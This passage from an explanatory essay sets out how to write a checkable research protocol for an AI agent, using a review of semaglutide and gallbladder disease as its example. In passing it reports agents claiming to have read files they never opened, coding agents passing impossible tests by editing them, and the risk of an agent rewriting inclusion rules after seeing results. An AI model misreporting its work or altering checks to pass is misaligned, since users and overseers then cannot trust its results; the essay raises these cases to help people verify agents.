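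Suppose a user asks an agent to "look into the side effects of semaglutide", a drug for diabetes and weight loss. The agent could write about nausea, rare cancers or patients' posts on social media, and could reasonably stop after ten sources or a thousand. OpenAI's developer guide has a more detailed sample request about the drug's economic impact, which asks for specific figures and reliable sources. But it doesn't define which studies count or when the search is complete. A protocol for the side-effects question might look like this:

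- Question: among adults taking semaglutide to lose weight, how much more often does gallbladder disease occur than among adults taking a placebo?
- Include: randomized trials that lasted at least six months and reported gallbladder disease in both groups.
- Exclude: trials limited to people with diabetes, animal studies, reports on single patients, and news articles.
- Search limit: three searches with agreed wording in PubMed, an index of medical papers, and ClinicalTrials.gov, a trial registry. The agent may make up to 20 further searches, only to find missing figures for included trials.
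- Completion: every result of the three searches is marked as included or excluded, with a reason. A table gives the number of participants and cases in each group of every included trial, or "not reported".
- Stop rule: stop when the list and table are complete. If the search limit comes first, stop and list the gaps. If the three searches return more than 500 results or fewer than two trials qualify, pause and ask.

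The user can now check completion by counting. If the searches return 212 results and the list has decisions on only 180, the review is incomplete, even if the agent reports that it has finished. This matters because agents in Smyth and colleagues' study often claimed to have read files they hadn't opened. OpenAI's deep research models return a record of their searches and the pages they opened, so a developer could also check that the agent opened every trial it included.

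A complete list doesn't prove that the searches were good, because a trial that uses unexpected terms may never appear in it. To test for this, the user could withhold the name of a trial that should qualify and see whether the agent finds it, as with the customer name held back for the final test of the CSV export.

Current products can enforce only part of this agreement, and the rest depends on the agent following instructions. ChatGPT can restrict the research to the two websites. A developer can limit the number of tool calls, but opening a page may count as a call, so a limit of 23 could end the run before the agent has read the trials.

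The narrow question covers only gallbladder disease, so it may miss the side effect that matters most to the user. Someone who doesn't yet know what to ask could start with a short run that only lists the reported side effects and the kinds of evidence for each, then choose one side effect for the full protocol.

If the agent finds a serious risk to another organ during the full run, it should record it in a separate list and leave the question unchanged. The user can then approve an amendment or start another run. An agent that could rewrite the inclusion rules after seeing the results might reach a tidy answer by excluding trials that don't fit, much as some coding agents passed impossible tests by editing them. If the user approves a change, the report should state what changed and which results the agent had already seen.
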